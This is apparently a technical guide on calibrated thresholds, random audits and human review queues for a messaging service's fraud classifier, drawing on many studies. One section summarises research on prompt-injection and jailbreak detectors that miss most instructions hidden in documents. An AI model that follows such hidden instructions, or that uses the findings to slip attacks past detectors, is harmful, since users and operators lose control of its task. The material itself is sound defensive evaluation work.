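A target for the average can also let through cases that should be reviewed. In the earlier example week, 25 of the 9,700 passed messages were violations, or 0.26%. Under a target of at most 1%, the service could also pass the 100 messages at 0.20, because the rate would rise only to 0.46%. But passing one of those messages costs 4 on average, and reviewing it costs 1. An organisation that knows its costs should therefore apply them to each message and use the curve only as a check.

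The error rate among passed messages can look reassuring when violations are rare. The 25 misses that week were 12.5% of the 200 violations. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid misses can set a target for the share of positives it finds. *Cost-effectiveness of Microsoft Academic Graph with machine learning for automated study identification* describes a team that collected research on COVID-19. The team set its classifier's threshold to keep at least 95% of eligible studies, which reduced screening by about 30% in a simulation on past records. It later used an updated classifier in its live work.

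### Testing a threshold on new cases

A threshold found by searching along a curve depends on which messages the experts labelled, and the search favours thresholds at which that sample happened to contain few errors. Calculating the threshold from the cost formula avoids this dependence.

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often this goes wrong. In simulations with 200 labelled cases, they chose the threshold that gave the highest coverage while keeping the observed error rate at or below 5%. On new cases, the error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall. The same procedure often failed on real recordings of machinery and on real and AI-generated images.

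A safer rule replaces the observed error rate with an upper confidence limit, and makes that limit stricter to allow for the number of thresholds tried. In Zhou and Wang's simulations with an exact binomial limit, the error rate never exceeded the target. But the safer rule needs many labels. When 10% of all cases were errors and the target was 5%, the simple rule automated 85% of cases and the safer rule less than 1%. At a target of 10%, the simple rule automated 98% and the safer rule 55%.

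Testing the chosen threshold on a second sample shows whether it still meets the accuracy target and how uncertain the review workload is. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) used the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on validation pages. Accuracy on test pages was 98.7%, with an interval from 97.9% to 99.4%, so the shortfall may be due to chance. The system accepted 70.2% of the test pages, with an interval from 58.7% to 84.7%. An office using this threshold would have to plan to review anywhere from 15% to 41% of its pages.

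As with any test set, the team must not adjust the threshold after seeing the results. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies this rule strictly, ruling out automatic decisions for a system if no threshold meets the requirements.

For the messaging service, a good test compares the forecast with the labels separately for each decision. Suppose experts label 1,000 random messages that the service would pass. The forecast is 10 violations, but chance alone could easily produce any number from 4 to 17. Finding 25 would show that the probabilities are too low. The service would then have to recalibrate and test again on a newly labeled sample.

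### Auditing the passed messages

To find misses, someone has to check a random sample of the passed messages. Even 300 checks without a violation leave room for a rate of about 1%, or 70 misses among 7,000 messages:

| Violations found in 300 checks | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Misses this allows among 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 70 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 110 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 180 |

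At the forecast rate of 1%, an audit of this size finds three violations on average. It can detect a serious failure, such as a rate of 5%, but it can't reliably distinguish 1% from 2%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the service would need about 3,000 checks with no violations.

The limits hold for a threshold fixed in advance. Using the same checks to choose among 200 possible thresholds raises the number of clean checks needed for a 1% limit from 299 to about 826, according to Zhou and Wang's formula.

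Audits in practice are often smaller. For *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, a review of published research, the language model Claude sorted 687 records, proposing 24 for closer reading and 663 for exclusion. People re-screened a random sample of 66 of the 663 and agreed with every exclusion. That is encouraging, but it is compatible with an error rate of about 4%, so some 27 eligible records could still be among the exclusions, more than the 24 proposed for closer reading.

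The audit should cover passed messages at every probability, including the lowest, because a kind of fraud that the classifier doesn't recognise may get a probability of 0.001. Extra checks just below 0.05 help show whether the threshold is in the right place. The service should also check some of the messages it acted on. If the forecast is right, about 5 in every 100 of those will be harmless.

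### Guarantees from conformal risk control

An audit detects misses after they have happened. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next case below a chosen limit. The loss must have a maximum, B, and must never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. If n labelled cases have an average loss of R at some threshold, the rule picks the least cautious threshold for which

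(n × R + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

Suppose the service wants to pass at most 10% of violations. It takes 100 labelled violations that it didn't use to train the classifier or fit the map, and counts a loss of 1 for each miss, meaning a violation it would pass. The condition is then (misses + 1)/101 ≤ 0.10, which allows 9 misses. The service sets its lower threshold at the tenth-lowest probability among the 100 violations, so that 9 fall below it.

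The rule adds 1 because it counts the next violation as a miss. The guarantee assumes that the old and new violations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 101 is equally likely. The next violation then has a 10 in 101 chance of having one of the ten lowest probabilities, so the chance that the service passes it is at most 9.9%. This is true even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, because only their order matters. With a limit of 1%, the rule allows no misses among the 100 violations. With a limit of 0.5%, the service would need at least 199 violations before it could pass anything.

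The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, but any one sample can give a threshold whose loss is above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a question-answering task with a limit of 0.30. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 0.2996 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the loss exceeded the limit in many splits.

The rule doesn't work for the error rate among automatic decisions, because that rate can rise when the threshold becomes more cautious. If 2 of 100 automatic decisions are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct ones, the rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives a guarantee for this case. The guarantee is weaker when removing a single labelled case can move the chosen threshold a long way, which is less likely if the classifier ranks cases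 well. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a joint guarantee on the error rate and the share of accepted cases.

#### Rare classes and new groups

The example above uses only violations because a guarantee for all messages together can hide failures on the rare class. Singh and colleagues show this with conformal prediction, a related method that gives each case a set of possible labels. The system decides a case automatically if the set contains exactly one label, and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. They aimed for the set to contain the true label in 90% of cases. On average over 15 datasets of tabular records, the ordinary method's sets contained the true label for only 30.5% of rare-class cases. A version with a separate threshold for each class raised this to 92.2%, but it sent 38.3% of all cases to reviewers instead of 12.5%.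 Singh and colleagues warn that the threshold for the rare class becomes unreliable with fewer than about 50 labelled examples.

Exchangeability fails when the service receives a kind of message that was missing from its calibration set. Zhou and Wang simulated this with groups of cases that differed in difficulty and in how common errors were. They set the exact binomial limit so that the error rate should exceed its target in at most 10% of trials. The error rate exceeded the target in no more than 1% of trials when the calibration and test sets both included all the groups, but in 11% to 30% when the test groups were absent from the calibration set.

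In their image data, errors varied widely between image generators. At one threshold, fakes from two generators made up at most 2% of the accepted images, while fakes from two others made up 23% to 30%. Setting the threshold for the hardest calibration group prevented most of the overruns in the simulation, but at a 10% target it reduced coverage from 62% to 2%. A messaging service would have the same difficulty with new frauds and would still need audits even with a conformal guarantee.

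### A test on a language model's answers

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several scores for deciding which answers a system can use without review. A language model with 2 billion parameters answered 81% of 10,705 validation questions correctly. More than 98% of the questions asked for a phrase from a given passage. The positive class here is a correct answer, so a high score means the answer can skip review.

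Their own score comes from a linear classifier applied to the language model's internal state after the model has written an answer. They trained it on answers that a program had marked right or wrong. For models whose internal state isn't accessible, they trained other classifiers on the text of the passage, question and answer. They compared these classifiers with the probability the model gave to its own words, the same model's verdict when called separately as a judge, and the confidence it stated with its answer.

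| Score | AUROC | ECE before Platt scaling | Brier score before | Brier score after | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Learned from text (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 22.7% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
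| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |

A buyer who chose a score by its ECE before Platt scaling would have picked one of the two worst in the table. The stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07 because it stayed close to the overall accuracy, but it took eight different values and hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. No threshold on it reached even 90% accuracy.

Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the learned score from 0.22 to 0.006 and left coverage at 62.1%. Before scaling, the score was underconfident, so the threshold for 95% accuracy was 0.53. A team that treated the raw score as a probability and set its threshold at 0.95 would have sent far more answers to reviewers than necessary.

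At 95% accuracy, about 3% of all answers were wrong and went unreviewed. In the review queue, 43% of the answers were wrong, compared with 19% overall. With the random forest, only 24% of the queue was wrong, so reviewers would have spent more of their time confirming correct answers.

Alves and Vermeersch first chose and tested each threshold on the same answers. They then used ten-fold cross-validation, choosing each threshold on nine folds and testing it on the tenth. The score learned from the internal state still met every accuracy target, and it accepted 61.9% of the answers at the 95% target. A linear classifier trained on text missed its 97% target, with 94.2% accuracy on the held-out folds, nearly twice the intended error rate. Its threshold for that target accepted fewer than 3% of the answers, so it depended on a few errors.

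The thresholds worked less well on new material. On 8,724 questions from six other datasets, the language model was right only 65% of the time. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the learned score, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a new threshold chosen on the new answers, coverage at 95% accuracy was only 20.7%. This is a best case, since the same answers were used to choose and test the threshold. Coverage at the same accuracy was at most 0.4% for the other scores in the comparison.

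The experiment used one small model and questions a program could mark. The ranking of the scores may differ for larger models, whose stated confidence can be more informative.

### A test on crash reports

In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction*, Chhetri, Baitullah and Das (2026) used police narratives and other data from Texas crashes that involved people with dementia. Their system sorted each crash into one of three classes: no injury, minor or moderate injury, and severe or fatal injury. The test set had 718 records, 73 of them severe.

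Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.089 to 0.033. The researchers then withheld the records with the lowest-confidence predictions from automatic classification. At 80% coverage, they withheld 144 records, and the average F1 score over the three classes rose from 0.522 to 0.560 on the rest. The average error penalty fell from 0.675 to 0.601 per record, on a scale where mistaking a severe crash for a harmless one carries a penalty of 5.

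Severe crashes did not benefit in the same way. The system recognised 38.4% of them at full coverage and 36.8% of those that remained at 80%. It underrated 45 of the 73 severe crashes at full coverage, and 36 of these errors remained among the automatic decisions after the 144 records were withheld. Withholding a fifth of the records therefore removed a fifth of the worst errors, the same share that random selection would remove on average. Even with perfect reviewers, the combined system would recognise only 37 of the 73 severe crashes.

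The queue did better on total cost. If reviewers had decided all 144 records correctly, each review would have reduced error cost by an average of about 0.97 on the study's scale, compared with 0.675 for a random review. An agency that mainly wants to find severe crashes should rank records by expected cost instead of confidence, and Chhetri and colleagues suggest including that cost in future rules. They used a single split of the data and gave no interval for the gain at 80% coverage, so the gain may be partly luck.

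### Testing with real reviewers

In both of these studies, nobody reviewed the cases that the system set aside. The results show how well a score selects cases, but not how well people then decide them. Much of the other evidence has the same gap:

- *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* tests its pairs of thresholds with mathematics and computer simulations.
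- Singh and colleagues simulated reviewers with a fixed error rate. Under their standard settings, the savings disappeared once that rate reached 18%.
- *READY or Not* (2026) counts human review as part of the system under test, but models its outcome.
- *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) leaves the time saved by real screeners to future work.

Studies with real reviewers give reason to doubt the assumption that review is free of errors. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* found that a single reviewer and a team of assistants made the same decision on only 72.8% of abstracts. The single reviewer agreed with the language model GPT-5.4 almost as often, on 71.2%. Disagreement doesn't show who was wrong, and the criteria in that review were unusually difficult to apply. But a service whose reviewers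 disagree this often can't treat every decision as correct.

In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked a language model's decisions about clinical trial documents. They confirmed 35 of the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence and all 24 in a random sample of the others. This is consistent with errors being concentrated at low confidence, although 24 checks are too few to rule out an error rate of 12% among the other decisions.

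A service can measure its own reviewers before launch by mixing messages with known labels into their normal work. If they clear 10 of 100 violations and remove 10 of 100 harmless messages, both error rates are about 10%, and the service should use the narrower review band worked out earlier for that error rate. With samples this small, the true rates could be from about 5% to 18%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends recording both error rates, the time per review, the agreement between reviewers and the share of cases left unresolved.

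The messaging service could also introduce automation gradually. Staff at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used to read every account of a workplace injury in a national survey and assign codes for the occupation and the type of injury. According to BLS's *deep neural networks*, software assigned just over a quarter of the occupation codes for 2014, and the bureau expected it to assign nearly half of a set covering almost all the survey's codes for 2016. The messaging service could begin by automatically passing only messages below 0.01 and acting only on those above 0.95. Reviewers would then see many messages that the final thresholds would settle automatically, and their verdicts would show whether it is safe to move to those thresholds.

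## What goes wrong once the queue is running

A queue that passed its tests can still fail in use because the messages, the base rate and the reviewers' workload change. The resulting errors are often in messages that nobody reads, so the service has to look for them.

### New kinds of document

When a new kind of fraud appears, the classifier may give it the same low scores as harmless messages. The calibration map then turns these scores into low probabilities, so the service passes the fraud without review and the review queue looks the same as before.

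Researchers have measured this failure in detectors of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in text that a language model will read, such as an email. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested detectors on 47,611 prompts from four collections. They included Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta in two sizes, and Jev, a commercial model whose vendor trained it to give calibrated probabilities. For Prompt Guard, they fitted a temperature to 2,000 other prompts and fixed it before the test. The larger version gave these results:

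| | Before temperature scaling | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 5.064 | 1.104 |
| Brier score | 0.817 | 0.439 |
| AUROC | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Attacks below a cut-off of 0.5 | 39,119 | 39,119 |
| Mean probability of those attacks | 0.011 | 0.287 |

The first two rows show a large improvement, but giving every prompt a probability of 0.5 would have done better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25. The detector had put 93% of the attacks below 0.5, and temperature scaling can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other.

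The missed attacks had a mean raw probability of 0.011, so at least three quarters of them must have been below 0.05, the messaging service's lower threshold. Scaling raised the mean to 0.287, inside the service's review band, but it also raised the probabilities of harmless prompts. In one collection, the mean for 89 harmless prompts with words typical of attacks rose from 0.070 to 0.295, so a band that caught the missed attacks would have caught many of these prompts as well.

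Most of the damage was in one collection, which made up 76% of the test and consists almost entirely of instructions hidden in other documents. Its loss was still 1.262 after scaling. In another collection, where half the prompts were attacks, scaling lowered the loss from 1.673 to 0.616, slightly better than always predicting 0.5. This is another reason to check each source and type of message separately.

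Lan and colleagues then sent the most uncertain prompts to a reviewer, increasing the number until the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks. With each detector, they had to send about 92% of all prompts. That figure depends heavily on the test, because 88.2% of the prompts were attacks. The reviewer was a language model, GPT-5.5, with a threshold so low that it flagged 98.6% of the harmless prompts in its calibration data. The combined systems blocked 41% to 46% of harmless prompts. With the researchers' illustrative costs of 100 for a miss, 1 for a wrongful block and 0.5 for a review, the systems cost at least 1.35 per prompt, while blocking everything without review would have cost 0.12. A service with rare violations and human reviewers can't use the 92% as a forecast, but it can still expect a wider review band to help little when the missed cases have lower scores than most harmless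 ones.

#### A misplaced threshold or a failed ranking

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and another vendor's detector. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in an ordinary benchmark and kept it fixed as the attacks changed. The detectors missed 1% to 14% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules. They missed 69% to 97% of instructions that were hidden in documents and changed the model's task without any harmful wording.

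The missed attacks had mean probabilities of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Any miss had to have a low probability, because the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028, but Biswas checked that most of the misses were far below the thresholds. Sending uncertain cases to a person would not have caught them, because the detectors had scored them as almost certainly not attacks.

An average calibration error can hide this. On a set of 838 documents, 60 of which contained hidden harmful instructions, the larger Prompt Guard had an ECE of 0.062, but its probabilities for those 60 were too low by an average of 0.907. A gap that large doesn't by itself show poor calibration, because even a calibrated forecaster gives low probabilities to many rare positives. Giving every document the base rate of 7% would have produced a gap of 0.93.

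Biswas also distinguishes classifiers that no longer rank cases well from those that only need a new threshold. On the hidden task-changing instructions, the three detectors had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.62 and missed at least 96% of the attacks, even with thresholds reset on the new documents. A language model used as a judge had an AUROC of 0.91 on the same material but missed 80% of the attacks at its old threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so there was room to lower the threshold. A new threshold or map can help the judge, but the three detectors need retraining.

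The service needs labels to tell these cases apart. Software that detects unusual text isn't enough. Biswas trained a model to distinguish the new attacks from the old ones, and it did so almost perfectly for every new set, including the jailbreaks that the detectors caught. When complaints or audits reveal a new kind of fraud, the service should send every message that resembles it to reviewers, whatever its score, until it has enough labels to compute an AUROC.

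The messaging service can also estimate before launch how its classifier might handle new types of fraud. *When Benchmarks Lie* tests classifiers of malicious prompts on 18 datasets by leaving one whole dataset out of training at a time. The service could do the same with types of fraud. For example, it could train the classifier without fake invoices, then check what probabilities the classifier gives them.

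### A changed base rate

Suppose fraud doubles from 2% to 4% of messages, while fraudulent and harmless messages each look the same as before. The odds correction described earlier gives the true frequencies:

| Stated probability | True frequency | Current decision | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | Pass | Review |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | Review | Review |
| 0.70 | 0.83 | Review | Act |
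| 0.95 | 0.97 | Act | Act |

All the points in the reliability diagram move above the diagonal. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows this effect in a simulation, where reweighting the classes brings the points almost exactly back to the diagonal. The pattern is easier to recognise with log odds on both axes, because every point is then the same distance above the diagonal, here 0.71.

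If the points form a line parallel to the diagonal, the odds correction is enough. If the line is tilted or bent, the service has to refit the map. As a further check, Tasche (2025) notes in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that the AUROC stays the same when only the base rate has changed. A clear change in AUROC therefore means that the messages within the classes have changed too, though an unchanged AUROC doesn't prove that they have stayed the same.

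Sometimes the base rate changes but the map needs no correction. During the holidays, the service might receive many more messages about parcels, to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.20 and of which 20% are fraudulent, as before. The base rate and the average probability both rise, and every point stays on the diagonal. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Applying the odds correction here would raise the 0.20, which was already correct. Tasche adds that the new base rate alone doesn't determine the new probabilities, because many different maps produce the same average.

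The service should therefore estimate the frequencies from labelled messages before correcting anything. Methods that use only unlabelled messages, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, would count a new fraud as harmless if the classifier scored it like a harmless message.

### Labels that come only from reviews

A running queue produces new labels every day, but a map refitted to them is based only on the middle of the scale, and its values at both ends rest on assumption. In the example week, reviewers label only the 200 messages at 0.20 and 0.60. The 25 misses and 5 wrongful removals get no labels, so the reviewers' labels would be the same if the service had missed 100 violations instead of 25.

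*To Defer or Not to Defer?* shows how the problem can sustain itself. It studies systems that learn from completed reviews how accurate a language model is at each confidence level. If the model does well by luck in the first few reviews at one level, a simple system stops sending those cases to experts and never gets the labels that would correct its estimate. Over 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, the simple system's regret (how much worse it did than the best possible policy) ranged from 11 to 10,658. The paper's method uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so it keeps requesting reviews until the evidence is strong.

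Collecting more labels from reviewers doesn't help if the score alone determines which cases they see. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when scores trigger the audits, an estimate that ignores this selection can stay wrong even with an unlimited number of audits. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with records labelled by AI, recommends that a person read all the flagged and ambiguous records and a random sample of the rest.

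#### Audits with known rates

The remedy is to audit some automatic decisions at random, record each message's chance of selection, and weight each label by the inverse of that chance, as with any sample drawn at unequal rates.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, use this method at Pinterest, where a model reads images and text to find low-quality content. The model handles the posts that simpler filters can't settle, passing some and sending the rest to people. It raised the share passed automatically from 20% to 42%, with a slightly lower estimated miss rate. The estimate is

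miss rate = weighted violations among passed items / weighted violations among all labelled items.

Here is a possible result for the messaging service:

| Group | Messages | Labelled | Weight | Violations found | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at 0.002 | 9,000 | 300 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Passed at 0.01 | 700 | 100 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Acted on | 100 | 50 | 2 | 47 | 94 |

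Without weights, 3 of the 130 violations found were among the passed messages, which suggests a miss rate of 2.3%. Weighting raises the estimate to 67 of 241, or 28%. The forecast for this week was 12.5%.

The weighted estimate of the number of misses is unbiased but imprecise. Two violations in 300 checks are compatible with anything from about 7 to 215 misses among the 9,000 messages. Even if the forecast of 0.002 is right, a sample of 300 will contain two or more violations in about 12% of weeks. The service should check more of these messages before it changes anything.

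Evaluators often cap large weights so that one label can't dominate the result. Gao and colleagues do this and also report unweighted figures as a secondary check. The cap makes estimates steadier but can hide the errors the audit is meant to find. A cap of 10 would reduce the 60 misses in the first row to 20, bringing the total to 27, close to the forecast of 25. Checking more of the low-probability messages is a better way to avoid large weights.

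The service needs the same weights when it refits its map, because they restore the ends of the scale.

### Backlogs and tired reviewers

When cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, each new case makes the later ones wait longer. The signs are a growing queue and a rising age of the oldest case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* shows that the best policy in this situation is to send a case to an expert only if the expected harm from an automatic error outweighs the burden of the review plus the delay it causes to other cases. The review band therefore has to narrow as the backlog grows.

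In simulations with medical exam questions, the researchers compared a method that follows this rule with one that ignores the queue. When experts could answer an average of one question for every five that arrived, the extra cost over 50,000 questions was 66 for the first method and 10,060 for the second. When experts could answer each question before the next arrived, the figures were 113 and 158. The simulated experts never made mistakes, and the setup included a cost for each waiting question, so the size of the gap won't carry over to other services.

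If the messaging service holds messages back while they wait for review, the delay annoys the senders and recipients of harmless messages. If a two-day wait raises the cost of a review from 1 to 2, the review band shrinks to 0.10–0.60.

If the service delivers the message before reviewing it, some of the harm happens before the review. Suppose half of the expected harm from a fraud has occurred by then. A review now has an expected cost of 1 + 10p, compared with 20p for passing and 5(1 − p) for acting, so the band narrows from 0.05–0.80 to 0.10–0.27. A prompt reviewer who misses half the violations would have the same expected cost as this late but perfect one.

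Managers can prepare a few pairs of thresholds in advance and switch between them at set queue lengths. They should log each switch, because switching changes which messages get labels. They should also decide in advance when to switch back to the normal thresholds, or the narrow band may stay in place after the backlog has gone.

Fatigue is harder to see, because tired reviewers may work as fast as before. The service can check for it by continuing to use the test messages with known labels after launch, spreading them through the day, and seeing whether the error rate rises towards the end of a shift. If it does, shorter shifts or breaks may help, and the thresholds should use the error rate for the whole shift instead of the rate when reviewers are fresh.

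### Reviewers who see the probability

Many review screens show the classifier's probability or proposed label. Reviewers may anchor on it, moving their judgement towards the displayed value even when it is wrong.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring on an AI's estimate with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 for the half of the images shown with a ten-second countdown and 0.41 for the rest, so time pressure from a backlog may make anchoring worse.

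The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points, but the clinical decision depended on whether the percentage was above 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold, which corrected 29 wrong answers but overturned 38 right ones. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because the experts did not repeat the assessments without AI for comparison. Still, showing reviewers AI advice can improve their average estimates while worsening the decisions near a threshold that a review queue is meant to improve.

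Reviewers may be especially likely to defer to the classifier on borderline cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most sure. This analysis covered only 206 trials by 27 people, and the researchers decided to do it after the experiment.

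Anchoring also corrupts the labels that the service uses to check its classifier. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label passages from community conversations by theme. Five people read each passage, and the majority decided. The majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when workers saw no suggestions, and with 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although the model was the same. These workers were not specialists and the themes were open to interpretation, so experts applying a clear rule might be less affected. The suggestions didn't save time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question.

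A service can ask reviewers to record a verdict before they see the probability. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged first were less susceptible to misleading advice. It also warns that people may keep their first answer even when the advice is right.

Both effects appear in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where some participants saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their own judgement. They kept their answer 84% of the time when it was correct and the advice was wrong, and 41% of the time when it was wrong and the advice was correct. Showing the advice in every case didn't lead to significantly different overall performance.

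For the messaging service, it is safest to hide the probability until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, then send the message to a second reviewer if the verdict contradicts a probability near 0 or 1. The first verdict should be the label for calibration. Audited messages should arrive in the same queue unmarked, since a reviewer who knows that the service has already passed a message may expect it to be harmless.

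### A monitoring routine

The log has to contain enough to reconstruct each decision and to weight each label. Gao and colleagues record the model version, score, threshold, decision and time, along with whether a label came from a review or an audit and the probability of that audit. The messaging service should add

- the calibrated probability and the version of the map
- the language, source and type of message
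- the reviewer's first and final verdicts, and whether the probability was visible
- the time spent waiting and the time spent on the review.

It should log the audit probability for every message, including those that the audit didn't select.

Each week, the service can compare the weighted number of violations with the sum of the probabilities, separately for passed, reviewed and acted-on messages. It should also track the queue's length and the reviewers' errors on messages with known labels. Reliability diagrams, AUROC, cross-entropy loss and results for each language and type of message need more labels, so calculating them monthly from weighted data is more useful.

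Violations are so rare that a single week's count is unreliable. If the forecast of 0.002 is right, 300 checks a week in the lowest group should find an average of 2.4 violations in four weeks, with about a 4% chance of six or more. If the service is missing 60 violations a week in that group, the chance of six or more is about 81%. Six violations in four weeks is therefore a reasonable trigger for a full investigation, and two in a single week is a reason for extra checks.

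*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) describes a similar way to use a limited number of labels. Its method reserves some for regular audits, collects a short burst of labels after surprising evidence, and tests a switch before keeping it.

The cause of a problem determines which part of the system to change:

| What the service finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| The probabilities are right, but costs, staffing or reviewers' error rates have changed | Thresholds |
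| All points are off the diagonal by the same distance in log odds, and AUROC is unchanged | Map: correct the odds |
| The distance varies with the score, but the ranking is still good | Map: refit it with weighted labels |
| AUROC has fallen, or a new kind of violation gets very low probabilities | Classifier, then map and thresholds |
| Experts disagree about what the rule covers | The written rule, then the labels |

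Someone should also read the misses that audits find. Gao and colleagues sort theirs by cause, such as a badly calibrated score, a model that misread the content or an ambiguous policy. Ten misses scored just below the threshold affect the miss rate as much as ten scored at 0.001, but the two groups need different fixes.

A new classifier needs a representative training sample. Gao and colleagues simulated monthly retraining on six months of Pinterest data and measured the miss rate when the lower-scoring half of the items passed automatically. In a test on the last month, the miss rate was 15.6% after retraining on a random sample and 71.9% after retraining on a sample concentrated on the model's known errors. Across all months, the miss rate averaged 21.7% without retraining, 17.7% with random samples and 13.3% with a mixture of random, uncertain and recent items. The researchers kept the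 mixture's share of positives and its distribution of scores close to those of the live stream.

Before a new version makes decisions, the service should run it alongside the old one on live messages, as Pinterest did for three weeks before launching its model. The service should also audit messages on which the two versions disagree, sampled at known rates, because the old version's reviews cover only the cases it scored as uncertain. It should keep the old classifier, calibration map and thresholds as a set, so that it can restore all three if the new version does worse.
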